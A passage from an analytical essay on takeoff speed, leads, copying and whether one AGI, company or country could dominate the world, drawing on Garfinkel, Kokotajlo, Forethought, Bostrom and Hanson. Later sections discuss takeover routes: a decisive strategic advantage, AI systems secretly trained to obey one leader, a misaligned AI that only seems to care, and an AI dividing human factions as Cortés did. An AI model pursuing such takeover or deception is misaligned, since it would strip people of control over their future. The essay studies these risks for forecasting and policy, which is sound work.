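Someone who accepts Garfinkel's premise can point out that many of these people acted late. Oastler started writing about factory children some sixty years after Arkwright opened his first mill, when anyone could go and see the problem. This objection holds for the factory laws and the Corn Laws, but not for abolition. Clarkson and his friends founded their society in 1787, just seven years after the date Garfinkel chose for his Englishman, so a rich altruist in London in the 1780s did have something useful to spend his money on.

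The defender can also say that the premise is about what one person could do, whereas hundreds of thousands of people signed petitions against the slave trade. This is right for most of the signatories, since no single signature can have made much difference. It is less convincing for the few people who started the campaign. They needed everyone else, but that doesn't make them replaceable, and Brown's research gives some reason to think that nobody else was ready to take their place.

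A better reply is that none of the abolitionists was trying to shape the world of 2000. They were trying to stop something they could already see was wrong, and the permanence of their success was partly luck. Americans who campaigned against alcohol were just as sure of themselves, yet the ban they got written into the Constitution in 1919 lasted fourteen years. Conviction doesn't guarantee that a change will last. But leverage requires only that a person can foresee the direction of her effect and that the effect lasts, and the abolitionists arguably met both conditions without forecasting anything about the 20th century.

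The campaigners didn't change which machines people built or how fast factories spread, and Britain's mills continued to get most of their cotton from slave plantations in the American South until the Civil War interrupted the supply in 1861. The premise therefore still looks sound for the machines and their most general effects on how people worked, but doubtful for the values of Britain, the first country to have the machines, where a few people with a clear moral goal probably did make a lasting change.

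## How the speed of AI takeoff affects the analogy

Clarkson had twenty years to turn Britain against the slave trade, and the members of Parliament who passed the Factory Act could draw on sixty years of experience with spinning mills. AI might leave people much less time. In July 2020 a reader named Elliot asked Garfinkel on an online forum whether the value of his analogy was "roughly proportional to how slow our AI takeoff is". Elliot reasoned that if the first AGI became more powerful than the rest of the world, anyone who had influenced its properties would have a huge effect on the future.

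Garfinkel agreed, although his reasons why people in the Neolithic were helpless had little to do with speed. One was the competition between communities that he had described elsewhere. Another was that norms and institutions drift even when nothing pushes them in a particular direction, and they drifted more before writing existed. A few religious and philosophical traditions have lasted a couple of thousand years in altered forms, but he knew of no formal political institution that had largely survived for more than a few thousand years.

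Garfinkel thought AI might differ from the earlier revolutions if one community became much more powerful than all the others, or if values became more stable once machines ran most things. Speed matters mainly to the first possibility, which he considered more likely if progress was sudden and concentrated in one place. Elliot asked whether a lead of a few months might be enough even if progress was smooth. Garfinkel replied that smoother progress makes it harder to see how one group could get far ahead, but he did not know how uneven progress would have to be for that to happen.

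### A lead and a doubling time

A simple model shows what the answer depends on. Suppose two rivals grow along the same exponential path, but one of them is ahead by a time L (its lead). If power doubles in every period of length D, then

leader's power ÷ rival's power = 2^(L/D)

For the industrial era, we set D to 30 years. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, estimates that countries have doubled their output roughly every 30 years in recent history. The other doubling times below are invented.

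| Lead | Doubling time | Leader's power compared with its rival's |
|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 30 years | 3.2 times |
| 4 months | 30 years | 1.01 times |
| 4 months | 4 months | 2 times |
| 4 months | 1 month | 16 times |
| 4 months | 2 weeks | about 400 times |
| 1 week | 2 weeks | 1.4 times |

A four-month lead gave almost no advantage in the industrial era, but it would give an enormous one if power doubled every two weeks. In the last row, takeoff is just as fast, but the leader is barely ahead because its rival is only a week behind. So Elliot's rule holds only if leads do not shrink as progress speeds up.

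The model assumes that nobody copies, steals or trades, and that a single number can measure power. The second assumption is already doubtful for the industrial era. Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that a 30-year lead in technology could be decisive in war. Iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and were soon obsolete themselves. He concluded that on several occasions in the last 300 years, one country could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. By the formula, a 30-year lead would only have doubled a country's output.

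Kokotajlo, who writes about forecasting AI, compared countries using Elo ratings, which chess players use to estimate who will win. If one player's rating is d points higher, her expected score is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Ignoring draws, an advantage of 400 points gives about a 91% chance of winning. Kokotajlo guessed that Germany was about 400 points stronger than Poland in 1939, and that the Axis powers were about 300 points weaker than the rest of the world combined in 1941, which would have given them a 15% chance of winning. He admitted he was no historian, and nobody can replay the wars to check these ratings. But the naval examples suggest that a side with a modest advantage in output can have a very large one in battle.

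### Do leads shrink when everything speeds up?

Kokotajlo started from Christiano's expectation that AI would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He reasoned that if a 30-year lead was once enough to defeat everyone else, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years might be enough during such a takeoff. Leads of that length seemed fairly normal to him for technology projects, so he put the chance at 30% or more that a single AI project, or a single AI, could gain what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to allow complete world domination.

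Within a few months Kokotajlo found a serious mistake in his argument, which he explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose the leading project has 90 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival gains 30 ideas a year, so it is three years behind. If everyone then innovates ten times faster, the rival gains 300 ideas a year, and the same 90 ideas amount to a lead of less than four months.

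In the formula, faster growth increases the leader's relative power only if its lead does not shrink in proportion. If the lead and the doubling time are both three years, the leader is twice as powerful as its rival. If the doubling time falls to 0.3 years while the lead stays at three years, the leader becomes about 1,000 times as powerful. But if the lead also falls to 0.3 years, the leader is still only twice as powerful.

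How the leading project's lead changes depends on how much of its progress comes from its own ideas. Kokotajlo compared two projects that keep all their ideas secret to identical cars that accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If the leader instead discovers only 10% of its new ideas and takes the rest from public research, it is as if a strong wind were providing most of both cars' acceleration, and the lead in time becomes much shorter.

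Kokotajlo still thought it plausible that one project could gain a decisive advantage. He guessed that a single company would probably gain one if it made 30% of the strategically relevant progress at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. But he accepted that his corrected argument supported nearly the opposite of his original conclusion, at least where many projects share in the progress. A faster takeoff gives a leader more power only if rivals cannot keep up by using discoveries made by the leader or others.

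### How quickly rivals can copy

Britain's export bans failed to keep its cotton machinery secret, although Slater's machines started about twenty years after Arkwright's first water-powered mill. If output doubled every 30 years, a twenty-year lead would have made Britain about 1.6 times as productive as a country following the same path. AI secrets might leak much faster, but that would make the leader's advantage smaller than Britain's only if leaks sped up more than progress did.

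Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that faster AI progress would probably not make ideas spread correspondingly faster, because leaking and spying would still be done by people in ordinary companies and governments. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, and still took four more years to make its own. A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* applied the same argument to countries. If one country were progressing at 100 times the normal speed, its ideas would not reach other countries 100 times faster. If a spy needs three months to steal a design, the delay hardly matters when power doubles every 30 years. But if power doubles every two weeks, the country with the design could become about 90 times as powerful as its rival in the meantime.

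However, rivals can sometimes copy AI advances without spying. Forethought points out that the Chinese developer of DeepSeek-R1 copied and improved on American companies' training methods. OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model included a graph showing how the model performed as it used more computing power to answer. Forethought thinks the announcement alone made similar systems much easier to reproduce. A company that sells access to its AI also gives competitors outputs they can use to train their own. AI could also speed up copying beyond a human pace.

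A leading country that wanted to stop others from copying its technology might have to give up a lot of money. Forethought describes an American AI that tells workers in Germany how to use existing factories to make better robots. Both countries would gain, but the robots and much of the know-how for making them would end up in Germany. The American government could ban such sales, but American AI firms would then lose revenue and might lose customers to Chinese competitors. Forethought therefore considers copying the strongest objection to the idea that one country could leave the rest behind, but is uncertain how strong it is.

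Access to a technology does not guarantee that people can use it, either. Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026) notes that income per person in Britain was about 5 times Mali's in 1800 and is about 25 times Mali's today. The designs of steam engines and spinning machines stopped being secret long ago. Colonial rule and many other things held Mali back, so the comparison does not measure how fast technology spreads. But it shows that a gap can widen for generations after the designs are public, because using a new technology also takes money, skills and functioning institutions.

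### When growth itself accelerates

So far D has been constant. If AI can do nearly all mental and physical work, people can invest output in more AI and more robots, which produce more output to invest. Forethought argues that growth could then keep getting faster, and illustrates this with the equation

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

Y(t) is a country's output after t years, Y₀ is its output at the start, and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is k × Y, so a country with twice the output grows twice as fast. This is Roodman's equation with B equal to 1, a stronger acceleration than the 0.55 he estimated for world history. Suppose k is 0.01 a year, the leader starts with an output of 2, and its rival starts with 1.

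| Year | Leader's output | Rival's output | Leader ÷ rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 25 | 4 | 1.33 | 3 |
| 40 | 10 | 1.67 | 6 |
| 49 | 100 | 1.96 | 51 |

If both countries had grown at the same steady rate, the leader would still have had twice the rival's output. In this example, the rival is always 50 years behind, since it takes until year 50 to reach the leader's starting output. That fixed lead becomes increasingly valuable because the leader's doubling time falls from 25 years at the start to five years by year 40.

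The equation makes output infinite in year 50, so something must slow growth down before then. It also treats each country as if it lived alone. Forethought accepts that countries which trade with each other grow more like a single economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if all countries got the technology at once and the others traded among themselves, they would outgrow it. A country or group of allies would need more than half of world output to leave the rest behind. Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Forethought calculates that a similar increase would take the United States to about 70%. (An eightfold increase in the share itself would be impossible, so the calculation presumably uses the ratio of American output to everyone else's, which would rise from 1:3 to 8:3.)

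Companies would find it harder to overtake the rest of the world, because being far ahead in AI does not immediately give them factories. Forethought imagines a company that has $1 trillion of machinery and other physical capital and nine months before competitors catch up with its AI. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of capital. If the company could double its capital every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. If doubling took a year, which was Forethought's estimate for the period soon after AGI, it would have about $1.7 trillion after the same nine months. Forethought later decided that rapid doubling was more plausible than it had first thought, because AI might have improved well beyond AGI by the time the company was expanding.

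### Less time for everyone else

A fast takeoff could give more influence to the people already in charge of the leading project, but everyone else would have less time to notice what was happening, work out what to do and get others to agree. If events moved 10 to 100 times faster than in industrial Britain, Clarkson's twenty-year campaign would take between ten weeks and two years, and the sixty years between Arkwright's first mill and the Factory Act would become between seven months and six years. A determined parliament can pass a law in ten weeks, but it is much harder to imagine people building a national movement from nothing in that time, even with AI's help.

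Slower progress would also help people trying to make AI safe. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, pointed out that it would let researchers do more of their work in sequence. Hiring ten times as many researchers for a tenth of the time is a poor substitute if one experiment has to finish before anyone can design the next. They also expected a slow takeoff to give competitors time to catch up and to keep the balance of power closer to what it is now, although they were not sure that this would be better overall.

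Garfinkel thought the main benefit of smooth progress was the chance to learn from mistakes. He imagined developers training a house-cleaning robot whose only goal was to minimise dust. They would discover that this was a bad goal long before the robot could take over the world, and probably before it could open a door. With smooth progress, developers would train many systems of intermediate ability over several years. If their training methods tended to make systems deceptive, he expected people to see some failed or less harmful deceptions before a catastrophic one. He thought that having many powerful AI systems would offer little protection in itself if most of them were dangerous, just as endangered gorillas can't rely on human groups to keep each other in check.

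*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* reconstructs the case that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, might make for developing AI sooner. The case is that time during takeoff is more valuable than time before it, so we should be willing to give up some of the earlier time to get more of the later. Like Hanson's advice to wait, this argument places the most useful work later, when people have more to learn from. But developing AI sooner is certain to use up some of the earlier time and might not slow the takeoff, in which case the trade would be a bad one.

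A faster takeoff may not even increase the good that the people in charge can expect to do. In the earlier formula for influence, a person's expected effect is the change in probability she can make times 2q − 1, where q is her chance of choosing the right direction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a laboratory director in a slow takeoff can change the probability of a good outcome by 0.01 and has enough time to raise q to 0.9. If her effect is permanent, it is 0.01 × 0.8, or 0.008. In a fast takeoff, she might have five times the power but so little time that q falls to 0.55. Her expected effect would then be smaller, at 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.005.

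### The dispute over how fast takeoff will be

The best-known debate about takeoff speed was in 2021 between Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano expected a slow takeoff, in which world output would double over some complete four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, nearly seven times the 20th-century average, so even a "slow" takeoff would be very fast by historical standards. Christiano gave fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

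Christiano's basic argument was that it is easier to build a worse version of something, and that a somewhat worse AGI would have almost as large an effect. If so, weaker systems should transform the world before anyone builds the strongest ones. He thought most technologies had developed this way, with nuclear weapons the biggest exception. He thought the best argument on the other side was that humans became vastly more capable than chimpanzees without a long series of intermediate species that were nearly as successful. But he considered this a weak comparison, because evolution did not select animals for being good at science, whereas AI companies try to make their systems useful.

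Christiano therefore said that slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact sooner. Yudkowsky thought this phrasing was disingenuous. It can mislead, since an effect that comes early relative to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) may still come at a late date.

If Christiano is right, people will see AI cause enormous changes before the most dangerous systems exist, and governments and campaigners can react to those changes. On Yudkowsky's view, the world might look fairly normal until shortly before one project pulls ahead. Influence would then belong mostly to that project and to whoever had prepared in advance. AI systems well short of AGI have since become widely used, as one would expect if Christiano is right. This is only modest evidence against Yudkowsky's view, because a sudden jump could still come later.

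A more recent argument for a fast takeoff concerns AI systems that do AI research. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers what would happen if AI could do all of this research while the amount of hardware stayed the same. Better software would make the AI systems better researchers, so they could improve the software further. But the easiest improvements would run out, so progress would accelerate only if the systems' added ability outweighed the added difficulty.

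Suppose the quality of the software first doubles in 12 months. If each later doubling takes 20% less time than the one before, the first five take about 40 months. If each takes 20% longer, they take about 89 months. In the accelerating case, any number of doublings would take less than 60 months in total, so progress would have to reach some physical limit or other obstacle within five years. Forethought considers acceleration plausible but not certain, and recommends that developers watch for early signs and put safeguards in place before they automate the research. After that, people might have few chances to take precautions at an ordinary pace.

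*Explosive growth from substitution* is more sceptical about how quickly this would affect the economy. It cites a recent study of Britain by Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, which found that population, wages and the stock of capital grew quickly after 1750, while land rents stayed almost flat. If the economy had still depended on land as much as before, rents should have soared. They probably barely rose because coal and steam replaced much of what people had needed land to produce, such as firewood and feed for horses. AI could similarly replace human labour, which limits growth today.

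But even if AI rapidly improved its own software, the economy would still need power stations, factories and other things that take time to build. *Explosive growth from substitution* therefore predicts that AI will affect growth gradually. It also places the key change around 1800, which is hard to reconcile with Crafts's finding that steam brought its gains only after 1830. Whichever date is right, Britain took decades to get from the first steam engines to faster growth.

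Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, expects similar delays with AI. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk based on his work with Sayash Kapoor, he predicted that AI's transformative effects would unfold over decades, and that there are limits to speed at every stage between an invention and its widespread use. One of his comparisons is with electricity. Factories had been laid out around a single steam engine that drove every machine through a central shaft, and replacing the engine with one large electric motor achieved little. The big gains came decades later, when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building. Narayanan recommends that governments make society more resilient and help AI spread.

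*AI is Not Normal Technology* quotes some of Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence for slow adoption. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but this accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours and raised labour productivity by 0.125–0.875 percentage points. Both ends of these ranges imply a gain of about 25% during the hours people used AI, so the overall gain was small mostly because they used it so little. The figures are more than two years old, and people can change how much they use AI much faster than they can change factories.

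The reply's main objection, that a slow transformation can still be different in kind from earlier ones, seems right. Sufficiently capable AI could help businesses reorganize to use it, whereas electric motors did not help anyone redesign a factory. AI could not shorten every delay, because managers would still have to trust it and construction crews would still have to pour concrete.

### What measurements of AI progress can tell us

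The usual measures of AI progress do not directly give D, the time it takes for power to double. One measure is the length of the longest tasks an AI system can usually complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. If this length doubled every four months, we still could not use four months as D, because a system that can do two-hour tasks is not necessarily twice as valuable as one that can do one-hour tasks. It might be only slightly more useful, or it might be able to do a whole job for the first time. Results also depend on which tasks the testers choose and how often they require the system to succeed, and a test without very long tasks cannot find the limit of a system that completes every task in it.

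An index that combines many tests into a single score has a different problem, which is that its scale doesn't directly measure power. If one system scores 150 and another scores 165, the second is better at the tests, but an army or company using it would not necessarily be 10% stronger than one using the first.

We might instead ask how much of their own research AI companies have automated. This is closer to the feedback that would drive a software explosion, but a large share of automated work can go with a modest increase in speed. If AI does a fraction a of the work instantly and people still do the rest at their old pace, the whole job becomes at most

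1 / (1 − a)

times as fast. Automating 80% of the work makes it no more than five times as fast, and automating 95% makes it no more than twenty times as fast. The gain is smaller if people have to check what the AI has done. Forethought reported in 2025 that the best AI systems could outperform human experts on some AI research tasks when both had two hours, whereas people did better with more time. That balance can shift as systems improve, but a contest on set tasks would still leave out choosing the question, waiting for experiments to run and deciding whether to believe the results.

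Economic statistics come closer to measuring power but lag behind the technology. *Explosive growth from substitution* proposes an earlier sign, the share of the cost of AI services that pays for human labour, from designing chips to building data centres. If this share became very small, AI could expand without more workers, and D might fall sharply. When the post appeared, the whole economy's labour share had not declined much in the 2020s, and nobody seemed to have seriously estimated it for AI's own supply chain.

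Leads are hard to measure too. We can compare the dates on which two developers released systems that did equally well on a test. If the front-runner changed every few months, that would suggest that no developer had a long lead in its public products. But a company may have a much better system that it has not released, and under some conditions it would have good reason to keep that system secret. Kokotajlo imagined the leading companies "going quiet" early in a takeoff for this reason.

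The gap between the best private systems and those that anyone can download is some evidence of how quickly others catch up. It could be small because the followers are good at research or because they are good at copying. Which explanation is right matters for forecasting, because followers who depend on copying may fall behind once the leader stops publishing and selling, while those who make their own discoveries can carry on.

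## What would follow if one AGI became dominant

If one project built an AGI more powerful than the rest of the world combined, the competition that left early farmers without a choice would no longer apply. The AGI, or the people in charge of it, could stop whatever they disliked, so whoever had shaped it might also shape the distant future. This weakens the analogy with the agricultural and industrial revolutions only if such dominance is reasonably likely and the people who build the system can steer it.

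### From a lead to a singleton

Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, described how one project might come to rule the world. It develops superintelligence some months before any other project, uses the head start to gain a decisive strategic advantage, and then prevents its rivals from building anything that could challenge it. Bostrom calls the result a singleton, a world order with a single decision-maker at the top.

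A lead of a few months might be enough for one project to become dominant if its takeoff ends before any other begins. Bostrom thought that two projects were unlikely to take off at the same time if a takeoff lasted only days or weeks, but that several might if it lasted years.

A project with the advantage could also choose not to use it. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* reports Bostrom's view that many of the things that hold people back would not hold back an AI. For example, most people would refuse to stake everything they own on a 50% chance of doubling it, because losing everything would hurt them more than having twice as much would help. An AI that only wanted as many resources as possible would accept the bet if the chance of doubling rose to 51%.

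The advantage needed to dominate the world depends on the period. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have been enough in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination can also take much more than the power to destroy. An AI that killed most of humanity and destroyed itself in the process would permanently change the future without dominating the world.

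### Hanson on "foom"

Hanson described a more extreme version of this story, which he calls "foom", in a 2017 post on his blog, Overcoming Bias. A small team and its AI system, both insignificant by the world's standards, find one big improvement to the system's design. The improved system helps the team find several more, while other teams improve much less. Within hours to months, the system is better than everyone else on Earth combined at some key task, such as stealing resources or making itself smarter, and it uses this ability to take over everything else. Hanson compared the team to the first one to build an atomic bomb, if that team had also had enough resources to conquer the world with it.

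He conceded that if this might happen soon, it could make sense for people outside the project to worry about it now. The methods he normally trusts to restrain organisations might fail against a system stronger than everybody else combined, and safety would then depend more on how the team had designed it. The only other reason he saw for society to worry this early was a wish for the present generation to tightly control all future ones, which he thought would be very hard and not obviously worthwhile.

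Hanson thought foom was unlikely. Yudkowsky had thought it much more likely when the two debated it on the same blog years earlier. Hanson stressed how much a person has to believe to expect it. They must think that machines will soon become much smarter than people and that a world full of smart machines will grow faster than ours. They must also think that a team that starts out small could improve its AI faster than all the other teams in the world.

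In a later debate he gave a historical reason for doubting this. Past growth depended more on ideas spreading than on anyone inventing them, and it has been hard for small parts of the world to grow much faster than the whole for long. They mostly grew by trading with other places, which then grew too.

One reply is that ideas could spread almost instantly inside a single large AI system, so a data centre might have an advantage that only whole economies had before. Another is that growth does leave some participants behind. Horses did much of the world's work in 1900, but later growth did little for them because people stopped needing them. Although these replies don't show that foom is likely, they make past growth a weaker guide, because every economy so far has consisted of people who had to learn from one another at human speed.

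### What the builders would have to get right

Even if one AGI became dominant, influencing it would give someone leverage only under further conditions.

The builders would have to be able to align the system, which means making it pursue the goals they intend. Suppose a laboratory tries to build an AI that cares about people's welfare but accidentally builds one that cares only about seeming to care. If that system took over, the laboratory's staff would have changed the future more than anyone in history, but in a direction none of them chose. In the earlier formula for influence, their power to change the outcome would be enormous, but q, the chance of changing it in the intended direction, might be no better than 0.5, which would leave them with almost no leverage.

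The system would also have to stay ahead despite theft and copying. A commenter on Forethought's article about outgrowing the world argued that leaks would become rare once AI systems had replaced a project's human staff, because no employee would know the secrets and no human spy could get a job there. On this view, even a small country could outgrow the rest of the world if it had a head start of years, or possibly months, and if nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong trade embargo. Other countries would have good reason to attack it and to impose an embargo. The argument also assumes that the AI systems would keep the secrets, so a project with misaligned systems might be unable to protect its lead.

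Finally, how much influence individuals have depends on whether a rival would have built something different. If Alexander Graham Bell had not applied for his patent in 1876, the world would still have had Elisha Gray's telephone. Two laboratories that train similar systems on similar data might likewise produce AGIs with much the same values. If the second laboratory would have finished three months after the first, the people who shaped the first AGI had little counterfactual influence, even if it became dominant. But similarity between laboratories could also increase an individual's influence. A researcher who publishes a safety method that every laboratory adopts will affect the dominant system without having to predict who will build it.

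Some invented figures show how much these conditions matter. Suppose there is a 10% chance that one AGI becomes dominant. If it does, there is a 50% chance that it stays dominant, then a 40% chance that its builders were able to choose its values, and then a 30% chance that a rival would have chosen importantly different ones. The chance that the builders' choice decides the outcome is

0.1 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.006

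Now take a researcher who has a 1% chance of changing that choice and would change it for the better 80% of the time. Her expected effect is 0.006 × 0.01 × (0.8 − 0.2), or about 0.00004. That is roughly twice what the Englishman of 1780 had left by the year 2000 in the earlier example. If all four conditions were certain to hold, her expected effect would be 0.006, which is 300 times his. So someone who is confident of the conditions should think that this researcher has extraordinary influence, and someone who doubts each of them a little should think she has far less. (As before, this leaves out the size of the stakes, which would be much larger for her than for him.)

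### Researchers, executives or the state

The example treats "the builders" as one person. In practice, researchers, executives and governments would all have some say, and how much say each has could change quickly.

The physicist Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and helped persuade the American government to take atomic weapons seriously. In July 1945 he and 69 other scientists signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless Japan had first refused published terms of surrender. Officials never gave Truman the petition. Szilard had done about as much as any individual to start the project, but by the time the bomb worked he had no say in its use.

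Executives can lose control to the state as well. In 1757 Robert Clive, an officer of the East India Company, defeated the ruler of Bengal, and the company later governed much of India. Parliament gradually tightened its supervision of the company, and in 1858 the British government took over its territories. An AI company that became powerful enough to threaten governments would presumably attract their attention much sooner, though it might have better means of resisting them.

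These examples suggest that researchers have the most influence early, while few people realise how important their work is and technical choices are still open. Later, their influence may depend on whether anyone still needs them. If a laboratory needs 500 people to train its systems, a few dozen who object can slow it down, but management can ignore them once AI does the research.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, worry about the same loss of bargaining power in governments and armies. A president who wants to seize power today needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, and they may refuse. AI systems loyal to the president alone could replace them. The head of an AI project might also secretly train systems to obey him, and an army could adopt those systems without knowing about the hidden loyalty. Or a few insiders might keep for themselves an AI far better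 than anyone else's at strategy, persuasion, hacking or weapons design.

Any of these routes could work if AI replaced the people whose cooperation a ruler depends on. The AI would not have to be stronger than the whole world at the outset, so these routes are easier to imagine than foom. They would also give a very small number of people an influence that nobody had in 1780. George III could not have governed Britain without officials, soldiers and a Parliament to vote him money.

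But the people who seized power might not keep it. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argued that leaders of such a coup would probably make it very easy for a misaligned AI to take power, because they would have to trust their AI systems to carry out the coup and couldn't easily use other people to control those systems during it. If the systems then kept power, the leaders would have been essential to an outcome they did not want.

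### Dominance without a sudden jump

Elliot, the reader who raised the case of a dominant AGI with Garfinkel in 2020, thought that even a fairly slow takeoff could end in a singleton. By the time anyone builds an AGI, people may already be directing many powerful AI tools that each do one kind of work. If one faster and more intelligent system replaced those people, the tools together might become much more powerful without any of them improving.

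Garfinkel replied that if progress were smooth, there would be no clear line between narrow and general systems, and AI would gradually take over managing other AI systems. He also wasn't sure that the managing system would need to be very general. He could imagine one that was good at deciding how much computing power to give each training run but could do little else. If he is right, one AGI is less likely to suddenly gain control of everything, but one organisation could still gradually gain control of most of the systems.

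A company could also become dominant by gaining control of a government instead of fighting it. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo reported that Christiano found it plausible for a major country to get far enough ahead to win a war easily, but not for something as small as a company. Kokotajlo answered that small groups often gain control of large ones. He imagined a company taking over the American government using AI-assisted lobbying and activism, usually after the company's own AI systems had taken over the company.

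One country could become dominant through economic growth, without any takeover, although copying makes it difficult to outgrow the others, as the previous section described. Forethought also considered whether a country could manage without foreign suppliers. No country can make advanced computer chips entirely by itself, for instance. But if a sudden end to trade cut every country's output to a third, a country that had produced more than half of the world's output would still do so. If its output was doubling every year, it would recover from the loss in less than two years. It could also reduce its dependence on trade gradually.

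A more unusual objection is that outgrowing others sets a dangerous precedent. If 100 people had equal shares of the economy and 51 of them formed a bloc that left the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might prefer that nobody started. Forethought doubts that this would stop a single country, because its government could prevent part of the country from breaking away.

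The United States would have to act as one, however, and Forethought expects that many Americans would dislike making friendly democracies poorer in order to dominate them. It considers two other possibilities more likely. The United States and its allies, which together already produce more than half of world output, might try to outgrow authoritarian countries. Or a small group might seize the American government and run it with obedient AI systems, which would let the group block sales that companies wanted to make. The first outcome would divide influence among the politicians, officials and voters of many countries, while the second might give nearly all of it to a handful of people.

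Other countries might act before they are left behind. In his 2019 post on slow takeoff, Kokotajlo challenged the view, as he summarised it, that several projects would always be only slightly weaker than the leader and that coalitions would form against it. Forethought concluded that it would be economically possible for one country to outgrow the rest, but its analysis deliberately left out military intervention, which a frightened nuclear power could use to prevent this.

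### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States tested an atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union did not test one until August 1949. For those four years, the United States was the only country with the bomb, but it did not become the ruler of the world.

Even when only the United States had nuclear weapons, it may never have had the power to force the Soviet Union to surrender. In mid-1946 it had only about nine bombs. The Soviet Union had just survived losing much of its territory and millions of its soldiers to Germany, so nine more ruined cities would not necessarily have made it surrender. By the time the United States had many more bombs, its monopoly was nearly over.

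American leaders also chose not to try. Some people, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic weapons. The American government proposed such control in 1946 without the threat. According to Dialogue Review, the plan collapsed when Stalin recognised that countries aligned with the United States could easily outvote his side, which would have secured American dominance for a generation.

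It's hard to say how much of this was weakness and how much was restraint. If the United States was too weak to dominate the world, an AI project would need far more than one superior weapon to do so, and short leads in AI are less alarming. If the United States held back, the decisions of Truman and a few advisers mattered enormously, and an AI or a less scrupulous government might decide differently.

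Superior weapons can win a war without giving the winner much control afterwards. *The Free World Must Prevail*, from the essay series Situational Awareness, argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's advantage in the 1991 Gulf War. The coalition lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000. But the coalition left Saddam Hussein in power, and when the United States overthrew him in 2003, it struggled for years to govern Iraq. A superintelligent AI might govern much better than the American army did, but an ability to win wars would not be evidence of that.

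### Britain's lead

Britain's industrial lead lasted far longer than the American nuclear monopoly. At its height the British Empire ruled about a quarter of the world's people, but it never came close to ruling the world. The United States had overtaken Britain in manufacturing by the end of the 19th century, and Germany overtook it before the First World War.

Kokotajlo suggested in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that no country gained a decisive advantage during the industrial revolution because each country's rivals had decades to steal its ideas and a whole economy to steal them from. An AI company might keep its ideas secret for the few years or months that mattered. This explanation is reasonable, but secrecy would preserve the company's lead only if most of its progress came from its own discoveries.

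Forethought proposed that a leading country could avoid a decline like Britain's by claiming resources in space, where nearly all of the Sun's energy goes, while it was still ahead. Britain's colonies were perhaps the closest equivalent, and Britain lost almost all of them.

### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Some people have taken over large areas with small forces. Kokotajlo used three of them in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020) to show that a conqueror doesn't need overwhelming power.

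Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people, and its capital, Tenochtitlán, had more than 200,000. Cortés took the emperor hostage and ruled through him for a time, then fought his way out of the city with heavy losses. He came back and defeated the Aztecs in 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies who resented Aztec rule. Francisco Pizarro arrived in the even larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during a civil war and an epidemic. He asked for a peaceful meeting with the emperor and captured him in an ambush.

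Afonso de Albuquerque helped the king of Portugal plan to take over trade in the Indian Ocean by seizing its strategic ports. He had largely done this by 1513, usually with about a thousand men. His enemies were richer than Portugal and sometimes had more cannons than he did.

In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo argued against what he called a simplistic model of military takeover, in which whoever wants to conquer the world must first become stronger than everyone else combined. The three conquerors started with a tiny share of the region's power and gained the rest by dividing their opponents and recruiting allies. Kokotajlo credited them with better technology and more experience of conquest and diplomacy, but not an enormous advantage in either. An AI might similarly begin by advising one human faction against another. If he is right, Hanson's description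 of foom overstates how much power an AI would need, because it could start taking over long before it was more powerful than the rest of the world.

Many accounts of the conquest of the Americas give disease a much larger role. Jared Diamond's *Guns, Germs, and Steel*, for example, emphasizes infections to which Europeans had some immunity and Native Americans had none. Kokotajlo replied that smallpox reached the Aztecs only after Cortés had captured their emperor, that it also killed Cortés's allies, and that disease played no part in Afonso's success. He said that reading several history books had not changed his overall view. His reply works quite well for Afonso but less well for Pizarro, who arrived when an epidemic had already weakened the Incas.

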